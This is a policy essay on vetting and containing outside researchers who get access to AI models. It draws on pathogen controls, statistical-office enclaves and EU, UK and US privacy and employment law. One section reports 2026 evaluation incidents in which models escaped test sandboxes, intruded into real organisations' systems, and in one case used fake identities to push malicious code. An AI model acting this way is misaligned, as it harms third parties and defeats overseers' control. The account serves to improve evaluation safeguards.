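Anthrax's dangerous properties change little from year to year, so reviewing a list of dangerous pathogens every two years is usually enough. But an AI model can gain abilities after release, when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to better software. Developers also release new models every few months, so a list of named models would be out of date before officials finished consulting on it.

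The alternative is to regulate any model that crosses a threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Computing power is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to risk, since a small model trained on hazardous data could be more dangerous than a large one trained on harmless data. A threshold based on tests of a model's abilities would fit the risk better, but someone would need deep access to run those tests before anyone knew which rules applied.

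Lists of controlled items can also omit dangerous components. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), a law article, criticises the select agent rules for covering whole genomes but not shorter sequences of concern. Similarly, a rule that covered only complete AI models would miss the changes made by fine-tuning, which researchers can store in a small separate file. Combining that file with a harmless model can produce a dangerous one.

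### Vials and files

Select agents are harder to control than nuclear material. The advisory board pointed out that a tiny sample of bacteria can be grown into a large quantity, so a thief may take enough without leaving an obvious gap in the inventory. Most listed pathogens also occur in nature, where laboratory security can't stop people from collecting them.

Model weights are in one way harder to secure than pathogen samples, because copying them leaves the original intact and the copy can reach another continent in hours. A thief must be able to keep a stolen pathogen alive to use it, but needs only suitable hardware to run a stolen model. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill to act on the model's advice.

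Model weights may be easier to protect in one respect. The weights of a leading commercial model exist only where its developer has put them, so screening the people with access blocks a larger share of the ways to obtain them than it does for anthrax. This advantage disappears once somebody publishes a model of similar ability, because anyone can then download that model instead.

### Registered laboratories and scattered researchers

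The select agent rules work through 230 institutions that have physical premises, inspections and a named official. AI safety researchers may work at a university, at a nonprofit with 30 staff, or alone at home in another country. The FBI requires applicants to be physically in the United States, and applying the same rule to AI access would exclude many of these researchers.

The developer could take the institution's place by registering the model, naming a Responsible Official and submitting outside researchers for the check. That would cover independent researchers. But the Responsible Official reads each form before signing it, so a developer in that role would raise the same problems with critics and confidentiality as one that sponsored clearances. It would be better to let universities and evaluation organisations register too, and to let researchers send the form straight to the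 government.

A pathogen researcher can use a single current assessment at several institutions, and a few hundred evidently do, since the programme has 9,225 approvals for 8,902 people. This arrangement would suit AI evaluators very well, because an evaluator who works with three developers could pass one check instead of three.

Congress would have to authorise this, because AI companies have no right to ask the FBI to search its classified files. It would also need to rewrite the grounds for refusal. A terrorist connection is clearly relevant to a model that could help make a weapon, but marijuana use in the past year is not, and refusing people for it might exclude more researchers in San Francisco than all the other grounds combined. The FBI has averaged around 4,000 assessments a year, so a few hundred AI researchers would add little to its workload.

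### Proposals for biological AI tools

The most direct attempts to apply this kind of control to AI concern biological tools, models trained on DNA, proteins or other biological data. Scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or design new molecules, and some of the same abilities could help someone make a weapon.

In February 2026, a group of researchers that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed in the journal *Science* to control some of the biological data used to train AI models. They suggested sorting the data into levels based on the biosafety levels that laboratories already use. Most biological data would remain open, but only vetted researchers could use the small part that would train a model to recognize what makes a virus more transmissible or better at evading immunity.

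The proposal avoids some of the difficulty of listing models, because data about a known virus is easier to define than an ability a model might acquire. Many of the laboratories that produce such data on listed pathogens are already registered, and their staff have passed the FBI's check. The proposal does less about data that is already public.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit that also works on biological risks, has proposed "managed access", in which developers match their checks on users to the risk of each tool. This is more flexible than a federal list and needs no new law. But it depends on developers who may be small academic groups with no security staff, and who have good scientific reasons to publish their models' weights.

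Screening cannot control who uses a biological AI model once its weights are public. The nonprofit Arc Institute openly released Evo 2, a model of DNA, in 2025. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on viral sequences. Anyone with the weights and suitable data could attempt the same without passing a check. Screening can still protect unpublished dangerous data and unreleased models.

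## Secure enclaves: limiting what a screened researcher can do

A researcher who has passed every check may still steal or lose something, or make a mistake. A secure enclave limits the damage by controlling where the researcher works, what they can access and what they can take away. Statistical offices have let outsiders study confidential records this way for decades, and AI developers are starting to set up similar arrangements for evaluators.

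### The parts of an enclave

The simplest measure is to have visitors work in the developer's offices on the developer's laptops, as Transluce's staff do at OpenAI. The developer can then block USB drives, install monitoring software and take the machine back at the end. Each visitor also needs a named account, because the developer can't tell from the logs who ran a command under a shared login.

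An evaluator can apply many of these limits in its own office. METR accepts only phishing-resistant logins, restricts most services to approved devices and controls which applications can run on its computers. Its monitoring software escalates some alerts if nobody resolves them within 12 hours.

Access should also end on time. Hurel and colleagues recommend making credentials expire automatically and searching for dormant accounts. They rate lingering access as a high risk when someone can change a model's internals or work on the computers that run it. That person could leave a way back in, so the developer has to inspect what they changed as well as close their account.

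In a no-export environment, researchers send their code to the model and the results stay in a holding area until a reviewer releases them. Limits on how much data can leave protect weights especially well, because weights take up so much space. At two bytes each, the 65 billion weights of the largest LLaMA model take up 130 gigabytes, so a thief smuggling out 100 megabytes a day would need about three and a half years to take them all. These limits do little to protect information short enough to write down or remember, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards or the number of layers in an unreleased model.

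Hardware-protected computing guards against the people who run the servers. The processor encrypts its memory so that even an administrator cannot read it. Before the developer sends the key that unlocks the weights, the chip produces a signed statement of which software it has loaded, a step called attestation. If someone has altered the software to save a copy of the weights, the statement will not match the expected software and the developer can withhold the key. However, in 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from such chips using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server to do so.

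| Condition | Threat it mainly reduces | Research it hampers |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises and laptops | Copying to personal devices, malware on a visitor's machine | Work by people who live far away or rely on their own tools |
| Named accounts and logging | Shared logins, unnoticed misuse | Tests that the developer should not see in advance |
| Access that expires | Forgotten accounts, old stolen credentials | Long experiments, and repeating a study after someone disputes it |
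| No-export environment | Bulk theft of weights or data | Sharing raw data so that others can check the analysis |
| Hardware-protected computing | Snooping by whoever runs the servers | Exploratory work in which the code changes every hour |
| Review of results | Secrets or dangerous details in a publication | Findings whose evidence is itself confidential |

Logging can also spoil a test. A developer that can read an evaluator's questions might train its next model on them, even by accident, and the model would then score well on the test without being any safer. Hardware-protected computing can hide the questions from the developer as well as the weights from the evaluator.

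### Reading activations, fine-tuning and holding the weights

A researcher who only reads activations can work through an interface to the developer's servers. For each word or part of a word, the largest LLaMA model produces 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers, or about 1.3 megabytes, so a text of 1,000 such pieces yields 1.3 gigabytes. Someone who exported enough activations could in principle calculate some of the weights, because the weights determine how one layer's values turn into the next layer's. It is safer to analyse the activations inside the enclave and export only the result, such as a classifier's accuracy. This suits a study with a clear hypothesis but frustrates a researcher who doesn't yet know which activations matter.

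Fine-tuning needs stronger separation. The developer copies the model, the researcher retrains the copy on the developer's servers, and the developer deletes it afterwards. The copy must have no route into the version that customers use, or a hidden change could reach them. The retrained copy may also no longer refuse harmful requests, so its answers need as much protection as its weights. This setup can hamper research on new training methods if the developer's tools offer only a few standard ones. An automatic filter on training data could also block the harmful examples that a study of tampering needs.

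If a researcher holds an ordinary copy of the weights on their own machine, little of an enclave's protection remains. The developer can require the researcher by contract to destroy the data, but cannot prove that no second copy exists. Hardware-protected computing is a middle option, in which the researcher's machine holds encrypted weights and the developer controls the key. Few studies need more access than that, but one exception is the development of new low-level software for running or inspecting models, which would keep failing attestation because it keeps changing.

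### How statistical offices let outsiders in

Economists and health researchers often need records about individual people or companies that a statistical office has promised to keep confidential. In the early 2000s Felix Ritchie and colleagues at Britain's Office for National Statistics developed a way to plan such access, now called the Five Safes. It asks five questions:

- Is this an appropriate use of the data? (safe projects)
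- Will the researchers use it properly? (safe people)
- Does the place where they work prevent misuse? (safe settings)
- How much could the data reveal about anyone? (safe data)
- Could the published results identify someone? (safe outputs)

The office considers the answers together, so a strong answer to one question can make up for a weaker answer to another. For example, detailed records might be acceptable in a locked room but not on a university laptop.

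Britain's "safe people" test is mostly about competence. Applicants for researcher accreditation need a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or about three years of quantitative research experience. They also take a course on handling confidential data, pass a test and sign a declaration. Accreditation lasts five years, and the UK Statistics Authority publishes a register of accredited researchers. The process doesn't normally include a criminal record check. Ritchie has argued that real researchers who break the rules usually do so out of carelessness or impatience, which training can reduce.

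The United States vets researchers more heavily. Its Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are secure rooms, mostly at universities, where researchers use confidential data from the Census Bureau and other agencies. To use Census data, a researcher must obtain Special Sworn Status, which involves fingerprints, a background check and a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Foreign citizens generally must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years.

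Britain and the United States both let researchers study sensitive business records in controlled settings, but only the United States adds a background check. Evidence that this check prevents leaks the British system would miss is hard to find. British accreditation is at least an example of a government accepting light personal screening where the setting is tightly controlled.

#### From application to released table

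Lena, a hypothetical economist in Michigan, wants to know whether small factories hire more people after they start exporting. Public tables don't follow individual factories, so she needs the Census Bureau's records. She spends two months writing a proposal with help from the administrator of her nearest data centre. The Bureau then considers whether the project is feasible, whether it would benefit the Bureau's own work and whether the results could expose a company. The records include tax information, so the Internal Revenue Service must also approve the project. These reviews take four months, and getting sworn status takes another three.

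In the tenth month, Lena enters a locked room and logs in to a terminal with no internet connection. The data stay on the Bureau's servers. After two months of analysis she has a table. She can't email it to herself, so she submits it for review with a note of how many companies each figure covers. A reviewer rejects one figure because only two factories in that county export, and each owner could subtract its own number to learn the other's. Lena merges the county with its neighbour. The reviewer also compares the table with her earlier releases, since subtracting one from another can expose a single company. Lena receives the table three weeks after she first submitted it and almost a year after she began.

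The durations are illustrative, but applicants often have to allow six months to a year before they see any data. That delay is tolerable for a study of factories but much too long for a study of AI models. Transluce's six-week assessment would be over before Lena had finished her proposal. An AI enclave would need to approve projects in advance, reuse researchers' existing approvals and review results within days.

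### The test environments that failed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had gone beyond the scope of tests run by outside evaluators and acted on real computer systems. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April. The tests measured how well the models could hack. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards and told the models to break into simulated networks.

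Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations from an environment run by Irregular, a security-testing company. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

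OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its own models, working from Irregular's environment, had also broken into a real website that happened to share the fictional target's name.

Staff at Britain's AISI deliberately gave models internet access so that the models could work as a capable human attacker would, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst sequence, a model used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had not told the models what they could use the internet for and was not monitoring the runs live. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff contained the incident within about an hour.

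#### New requirements for evaluators

Reuters reports that Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and resumed them once new safeguards were in place. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The last column of the table gives the likely costs of these practices.

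| Weakness | What Anthropic now asks | Likely cost to the research |
|---|---|---|
| A connection left open by mistake | No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | Less realistic tests |
| Unknown flaws in the sandbox | Let the model look for a way out first, offline and under close supervision | More preparation, which is hardest for small teams |
| Tasks that cannot be completed, which push models to look elsewhere | Confirm that each task has a solution | Little, apart from the extra work |
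| Unstated limits | State in every prompt what the model may and may not do | The instructions may change the behaviour under test |
| Problems found only afterwards | A live monitor that alerts a person and ends the run | False alarms may interrupt valid tests |

Live monitoring is probably the most valuable of these. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one.

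AISI drew similar lessons and will add live monitoring, check that tasks are solvable, and require staff to justify internet access each time. OpenAI promised in August to review how it and its testers agree on isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions, but did not announce finished rules.

#### Whether vetting could have helped

No background check would have prevented these incidents. Neither the companies' accounts nor AISI's describe a dishonest tester. AISI's standard terms already require a criminal record check before appointment. None of Anthropic's new practices concerns who the testers are. Training and a competence test, as in British accreditation, might have helped a little, because someone has to know how to confirm that a sandbox is sealed.

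The environments were only part of the cause. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August it also blamed the models' tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. One of the three Claude models involved stopped when it realised that its target was real, while another carried on. An enclave for AI research therefore has to contain the model as well as the researcher.

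Personal screening may still be useful despite these cases. When outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview in April, the environment failed, but Tom's Hardware reports that a contractor's worker also used authorised access to get in and then let others use the model. Better screening might have prevented this, but only if the worker's past included warning signs.

Responsibility was also unclear. Hurel and colleagues assign every technical control to the developer, which makes sense when the developer runs the environment. But Irregular ran its own environment, and Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. A contract should name the person who confirms that the environment is sealed before each test.

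### Who controls the enclave

A strong enclave can justify lighter personal screening because a dishonest visitor can steal less. This would help most with people who are hard to vet, such as recent immigrants with few local records. Suppose a foreign student wants to train classifiers on a model's activations and will take away only reviewed summaries. An identity check and a call to her supervisor could reasonably be enough. The case for lighter screening is weaker if she will learn something dangerous that she can remember after she leaves, such as a reliable way past the model's safeguards.

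The drawback is that whoever runs the enclave also controls what the researcher can find. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more. Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models that are only for internal use, so the public won't read about them even if they include the most serious problem it finds. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report.

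Researchers may also get access to an enclave too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from the wider access it recommends, but a test clearly can't prevent something that happened months earlier.

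Control over timing also matters after the research ends. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify when the finding is that a company's safety claim was wrong.

Developers allow evaluators to describe some of these limits. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss in its assessment of Anthropic. According to Сизов, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions are justified. Readers then know where the gaps are, but still can't judge the missing evidence themselves.

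Lena's reviewer has an easier job than a reviewer at an AI developer would. Lena's reviewer applies rules about how many companies lie behind a figure, and the Census Bureau has little stake in whether exporting helps factories. An AI developer reviews findings about its own products, and outsiders can't easily check its claim that something is commercially sensitive. Before a project starts, developers could publish their rules for releasing results, as the statistical offices do. They could also set a deadline for objections and let an outside reviewer settle disputes.

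A university or government institute could run the whole enclave instead. It would have less reason than the developer to hide bad results, but the developer would have to put its weights in a second location, which gives thieves another target. It seems better to keep the model on the developer's servers and have an outside body make the final decision about which results can leave the enclave.

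## What data protection and employment law allow

The law where an outside researcher lives limits which records a developer may collect for screening and how it may use them. These limits are much tighter in Europe than in the United States.

Suppose a company in San Francisco wants to give two independent researchers, Amina and Jun, fine-tuning access on its own servers, without hiring or paying them. Amina is a British citizen living in London. Ten years ago, when she was 20, she received a six-month suspended prison sentence for breaking into a college's computer system. Jun is a Chinese citizen living in Berlin. The company wants to ask both for their nationality, an identity document and a face scan, and to check their criminal records, credit reports and social media.

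### Finding a legal ground

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations do with information about identifiable people. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Both can apply to a company with no European office if it offers services, even free ones, to people in the EU or Britain, so they very probably cover this company's programme. METR's *Privacy Notice* (2026) names a representative for people in the EU, as the GDPR requires of many organisations with no office there.

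The company needs one of six legal grounds for handling the researchers' data. Consent is one of them, but it counts only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. The German data protection association GDD advises in *Datenschutz im Bewerbungsverfahren* (2025) that job applicants' consent usually fails this test because they want the job. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view of consent in automated hiring, according to the law firm Wiggin. Amina and Jun aren't applying for jobs, but very few companies have frontier models, and saying no would end their projects. They could also withdraw their consent halfway through.

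"Legitimate interests" is a stronger legal basis. The company has to identify a real interest, show that it needs the data to protect that interest, and weigh the interest against the researcher's rights. Britain relaxed this test on 5 February 2026. Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that organisations can now use data for certain purposes, including preventing crime, without weighing their interest against the person's rights. A company worried about theft might try to rely on this, but it would still have to show that the check was necessary.

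In Germany, GDD treats steps taken at the applicant's request before a contract as the main legal ground for handling job applications. It warns employers against using legitimate interests to collect details that this ground wouldn't cover. The same ground could support some checks on Jun, since he would be asking for an access agreement.

Necessity is the hardest thing to show under any of these grounds. The ICO's *Pre-employment vetting of candidates* tells employers to vet people only if the law requires it or they can identify a significant and particular risk. A developer could plausibly cite any of its examples, which include theft, breaches of national security and the disclosure of trade secrets. But the employer must also check that nothing less intrusive would work. If Amina can only fine-tune a copy that stays in a secure enclave, the company has less reason to investigate her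 past than if it were sending her the weights.

The ICO's guidance was still a draft in July 2026, so it shows how the regulator thinks but does not bind anyone. In it, the ICO advises against vetting every candidate. A developer could follow that advice by judging research proposals first and then checking only the people it has chosen.

### Identity documents and face scans

A passport check is the easiest to justify, because the company has to know whom it is giving access to. The company should collect no more data than it needs, so a note that staff saw a valid passport is safer than a stored copy. Under German law, anyone other than the holder needs the holder's consent to copy a German passport or identity card, and may not pass the copy on.

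A face scan is much harder to justify. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies. This rule covers the numerical template that face-matching software makes from a photograph, but not an ordinary photograph itself. The most likely exception is explicit consent, which again requires a real choice. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The ICO found that the company had not given staff a clear alternative.

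The developer can solve this by offering to have an employee compare Amina's face with her passport, in person or on a video call, which produces no biometric template. For a programme with a few dozen researchers, this would cost very little.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception for identity checks in which the person keeps sole control of the biometric data, for example on their own phone. The exception would not cover a company whose verification provider keeps the face templates on the provider's servers.

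### Criminal records

Article 10 of the GDPR allows organisations to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where national law specifically authorises it, so a legitimate interest isn't enough.

British law authorises background checks for several purposes, including preventing unlawful acts. The Information Commissioner's Office expects the employer to get the candidate's agreement, to check only the person it intends to appoint, and in most cases to write an assessment of the risks to that person's privacy.

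The company can't choose how much a criminal record certificate shows. In England and Wales, anyone can order a basic certificate about themselves, which lists their unspent convictions. A conviction becomes spent after a period that depends on the sentence, and the person may then generally deny having it. The law allows more detailed certificates only for listed roles, such as work with children, and AI research isn't one of them.

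Amina's conviction became spent about 18 months after her sentence. Her basic certificate will be blank, and the law allows her to tell the company that she has no convictions. British law therefore hides the offence that a company guarding model weights would most want to know about. This is a real drawback, although her ten years of lawful work are probably a better guide to how she will behave.

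Data protection law entitles Amina to request her own police file, but in Britain it is a criminal offence to demand that someone do this and hand over the file. The offence covers recruitment, contracts for services, and companies that make the demand a condition of a service they offer to the public, so it may protect Amina even though she isn't applying for a job.

German employers can't order a criminal record certificate themselves either. Jun would request it from the federal register and show it to the company. The certificate normally omits a fine of up to 90 days' income or a prison sentence of up to three months if it is his only conviction, and he may then call himself unconvicted. The certificate would also reveal little about his years in China.

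In Germany an employer may ask only about matters relevant to the particular job. GDD notes that applicants have a "right to lie" when asked an impermissible question. A conviction for data theft would clearly be relevant to model access, while one for drink-driving would not. It is less clear whether a private company may demand the certificate from someone who is not applying for a job, because the German rules on such data were written mainly for employment. It would be cautious to look at Jun's certificate, record only that it raised no relevant concern, and give it back.

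### Credit reports

The ICO tells employers not to run credit checks routinely and to explain why a particular role needs one. German practice is similar, and largely confines questions about debt to jobs with responsibility for money.

A developer would struggle to justify a credit check on Amina or Jun. The US biosecurity board saw little use in credit checks even for people who handle dangerous pathogens, and a company that cannot show that a check works will find it hard to show that the check is necessary. California also bars most employers from using credit reports, but it exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, so the same company could probably run a credit check on its own engineers in San Francisco.

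### Web searches and social media

A German court case from 2025 shows how an employer can mishandle a simple web search. A lawyer applied for a university job that included advising the office for discrimination complaints. One member of the selection panel recognised his name, and a search turned up a Wikipedia article about his trial for fraud. According to GÖRG's *Background checks during the application process* (2025), the criminal court had found that he made sham job applications to claim compensation for discrimination, but his conviction was not yet final. The university rejected him without telling him that it had collected this information.

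A regional court awarded him €1,000 because the university had failed to inform him, and the Federal Labour Court upheld the award in June 2025. He did not get damages for losing the job, because the university had good reason to doubt his suitability.

Law firms disagree about whether the search itself was legal. GÖRG reads the Federal Labour Court as confirming that it was, because the panel had a specific reason to look. HÄRTING's *Google applicant search 2.0* also concludes that such searches are allowed in principle if the employer tells the applicant. But Orrick's *Navigating Employee Privacy* (2025) reports that the court found no valid legal ground for collecting the data about the criminal case. Whichever reading is right, a developer can stay fairly safe by searching only when it has a specific reason to, telling researchers what it found and letting them respond.

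*Bewerberdatenschutz und Recruiting im Fokus* (2024), from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), rules out background checks on private networks such as Facebook but accepts them on networks used mainly for work, such as LinkedIn. X is harder to classify because people use it both privately and for work. Checking Jun's papers and public code should raise no difficulty.

Recording a researcher's opinions is more delicate. Suppose Amina has posted that every company should publish its models' weights. The post could suggest a motive for leaking, but it might also count as a political opinion, which Article 9 protects in the same way as a face scan. Article 9 makes an exception for information that a person has obviously made public, but the company would still need a legal ground and a good reason to record it. Asking Amina whether she will keep to the confidentiality agreement is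 less intrusive and seems at least as informative.

The ICO recommends that the employee who searches social media should not make the decision, and in one example that employee passes on only what is relevant to the role. If a developer did the same for outside researchers, it would also be harder for a manager to reject someone over old posts criticising the company.

Having to pay €1,000 won't deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Regulators can do more, because they can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches of the GDPR.

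### Nationality

Data protection law doesn't specially protect nationality, but it does specially protect ethnic origin, which answers about birthplace or ancestry may reveal. The company can ask Jun about his citizenship if it needs to know, for instance to comply with US export controls, but rejecting him because of his answer is legally riskier.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race. An employer generally can't justify refusing someone directly because of their nationality. The Act makes an exception for proportionate measures to protect national security, which a company could probably use more easily if the government had asked it to act. A rule that applies to everyone, such as a minimum period of residence, counts at most as indirect discrimination, which a company can try to justify.

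German equality law covers ethnic origin and does not mention nationality, but a ban on Chinese citizens could still amount to indirect ethnic discrimination. In May 2025, the Federal Labour Court held that the law's employment rules apply to anyone who submits a job application, whether or not it is serious (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2025). Jun has not applied for a job, but another part of the law covers services available to the public. It is uncertain whether a small, selective research programme would qualify.

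American employers may not discriminate in hiring by national origin. They also may not discriminate by citizenship status among citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law or government contract requires it. This second protection doesn't cover people on temporary visas. Export controls give employers a reason to ask some questions but do not justify every demand. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department objected that its export-compliance process required permanent residents to show a foreign passport. Because these rules are about hiring, they would do little to protect an unpaid researcher in Berlin.

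### Automated refusals, old files and transfers abroad

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. HmbBfDI stresses that human review satisfies the rule only if the reviewer is really free to reject the software's recommendation. If Jun's passport repeatedly fails an automated check and, as at OpenAI, support staff cannot overrule the result, he could argue that the company has broken the rule. He would have to show that losing access affected him significantly, which seems plausible if his research depended on it.

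Britain relaxed its version of the rule on automated decisions in February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a permission with safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) says the stricter approach still applies to decisions involving specially protected data. So the company has more freedom to automate a check of Amina's publications than a face match.

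Since June 2026, British organisations have needed a procedure for data protection complaints, under the timetable in the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Amina can use this procedure to object before she goes to the regulator.

After deciding whether to grant access, the company should delete most of what it collected. The ICO wants employers to destroy vetting information as soon as they reasonably can, though they may keep a record of the outcome. METR keeps job applicants' data indefinitely so that it can consider them for later roles, and deletes it on request. That looks hard to reconcile with the European rule against keeping data longer than necessary. Keeping criminal records and passport scans indefinitely would be worse, because someone could steal them.

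The GDPR also restricts sending the data to America. If Jun types his details straight into the company's American website, European regulators don't regard that as a transfer by the company, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. If a European office or screening firm collects the data and forwards them, the sender needs an approved route, usually the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which American companies can join, or standard contract clauses. An EU court rejected a challenge to the framework in September 2025. Britain has its own arrangement with the United States, and since February 2026 it can approve other countries only if their data protection is not materially lower than its own.

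Even when the transfer route is approved, the sender may not forward everything. CMS's *EuGH* describes a German case from May 2025 in which an employee received €200 because his employer had given its parent company more personal data than necessary. A Berlin office could avoid this by checking Jun's documents itself and telling the San Francisco office only that he had passed.

### The American rules on background checks

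Suppose the company also wants to screen Dana, a researcher in Chicago. American law focuses more on how the company carries out a check than on whether the check is necessary. The main federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers criminal record reports as well as credit reports when a company buys them from a screening firm. It doesn't apply when a manager searches the web himself.

The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which enforces the Act, sets out the steps for an employer:

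1. Tell the person in a separate written document that it may use a report in its decision.
2. Get the person's written permission.
3. Before refusing someone because of the report, send them a copy and a summary of their rights.
4. After refusing, tell them which firm supplied the report, that they can dispute it, and that they can get a free copy from the firm within 60 days.

The third step is the most valuable to an honest researcher, because screening firms sometimes report the wrong person's record. The FTC's *When is an employment background screening company a “consumer reporting agency”?* gives the example of a report that lists the convictions of someone with a different middle name or date of birth. Researchers with very common names are presumably more likely to have this happen to them.

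Mistakes in background check paperwork can be expensive even if they harm nobody. In June 2026 a California appeals court ruled in favour of people who had applied to the trucking company CRST. Proskauer's *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc., 120 Cal. App. 5th 1190 (2026)* (2026) explains that their claim concerned the forms CRST used to disclose its checks and get permission for them. HRD's *California ruling expands FCRA background check class action risk* (2026) reports that applicants can now sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act in California courts without proving a concrete injury.

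Another pending case could widen the Act's reach. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software assesses candidates. They allege that the company secretly built profiles of them from sources such as social media and location data, according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. If such profiles count as background reports, a developer that bought an automated risk score for each researcher would have to follow the same four steps.

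**Criminal records.** Federal discrimination law allows employers to consider criminal records, but it can prohibit a blanket rule that excludes far more people of one race without a business need. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has long advised employers to consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases against such blanket rules, but applicants can still sue. California generally bars employers with five or more staff from asking about convictions before making a conditional offer. The employer must then assess the individual case and let the applicant respond.

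**Face scans.** Illinois requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect a face scan. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) notes that individuals can sue. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for an intentional one, according to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery instead of one per scan, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to older cases that were still pending. The law protects anyone whose face a company scans, so Dana doesn't have to be an employee to be covered.

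### Researchers who are not applying for a job

Several of these protections may not cover Dana, because they were written for employees and job applicants. According to SHRM, a human resources association, a series of federal trial courts have held since 2012 that the Fair Credit Reporting Act's requirements for employment checks don't apply to independent contractors, while the FTC has interpreted them more broadly. Farella Braun + Martel's *Are You Background Checking Your Contractors?* found California courts more inclined to protect people who are not employees. Dana is even less like an employee than a contractor is, because the company isn't paying her for work.

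The table gives the likely position of each group. Several entries are predictions, because no court seems to have decided a case about access to an AI model.

| Protection | Job applicant | Paid contractor | Unpaid outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British right not to reveal spent convictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British ban on nationality discrimination | Yes | Usually | Only if the access counts as a service to the public |
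| US right to see a report before refusal | Yes | Courts and the FTC disagree | Doubtful |
| US notice after a refusal based on a report | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| California limits on asking about convictions | Yes | Generally not | No |
| Illinois rules on face scans | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even within the United States, protection can depend on location. San Francisco's ordinance on criminal records defines employment to include contracted work and unpaid training, so an evaluator who works inside a developer's San Francisco office has a better claim to protection than Dana does in Chicago.

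The difference matters most when the company's information is wrong. Amina and Jun can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected. If a screening firm confuses Dana with a convicted fraudster, she may learn of the mistake only after the company has refused her and the research place has gone to someone else. Developers could prevent this by voluntarily giving every outside researcher the report and a week to respond before making a decision. One employment lawyer called the Act's requirements "not that onerous" in an interview with SHRM, and some companies already apply them to both employees and contractors.

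Universities don't necessarily fill the gap with their own checks. MIT's *7.13 Background Checks* (2026) requires a criminal record check for new faculty, staff and postdoctoral researchers. It generally exempts students, and allows checks on visitors and affiliates only in limited circumstances and with a senior officer's approval. A developer therefore can't assume that MIT has checked an applicant with an MIT address.

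### Government clearance

Governments work under different rules when they vet people for national security. The GDPR does not cover national security, which remains the responsibility of each EU country, and HmbBfDI's advice on background checks expressly excludes vetting under Germany's security laws. British vetting officers can consider spent convictions, so Amina would have to disclose her sentence if she applied for Security Check (SC) clearance, though they might still approve her. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that an employment appeals board could not review the substance of a decision to deny clearance, and courts have rarely done so since.

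A company does not gain these powers by calling its own process a clearance. MIT runs ordinary background checks on campus, while Lincoln Laboratory, its defence research centre, administers a separate clearance process.

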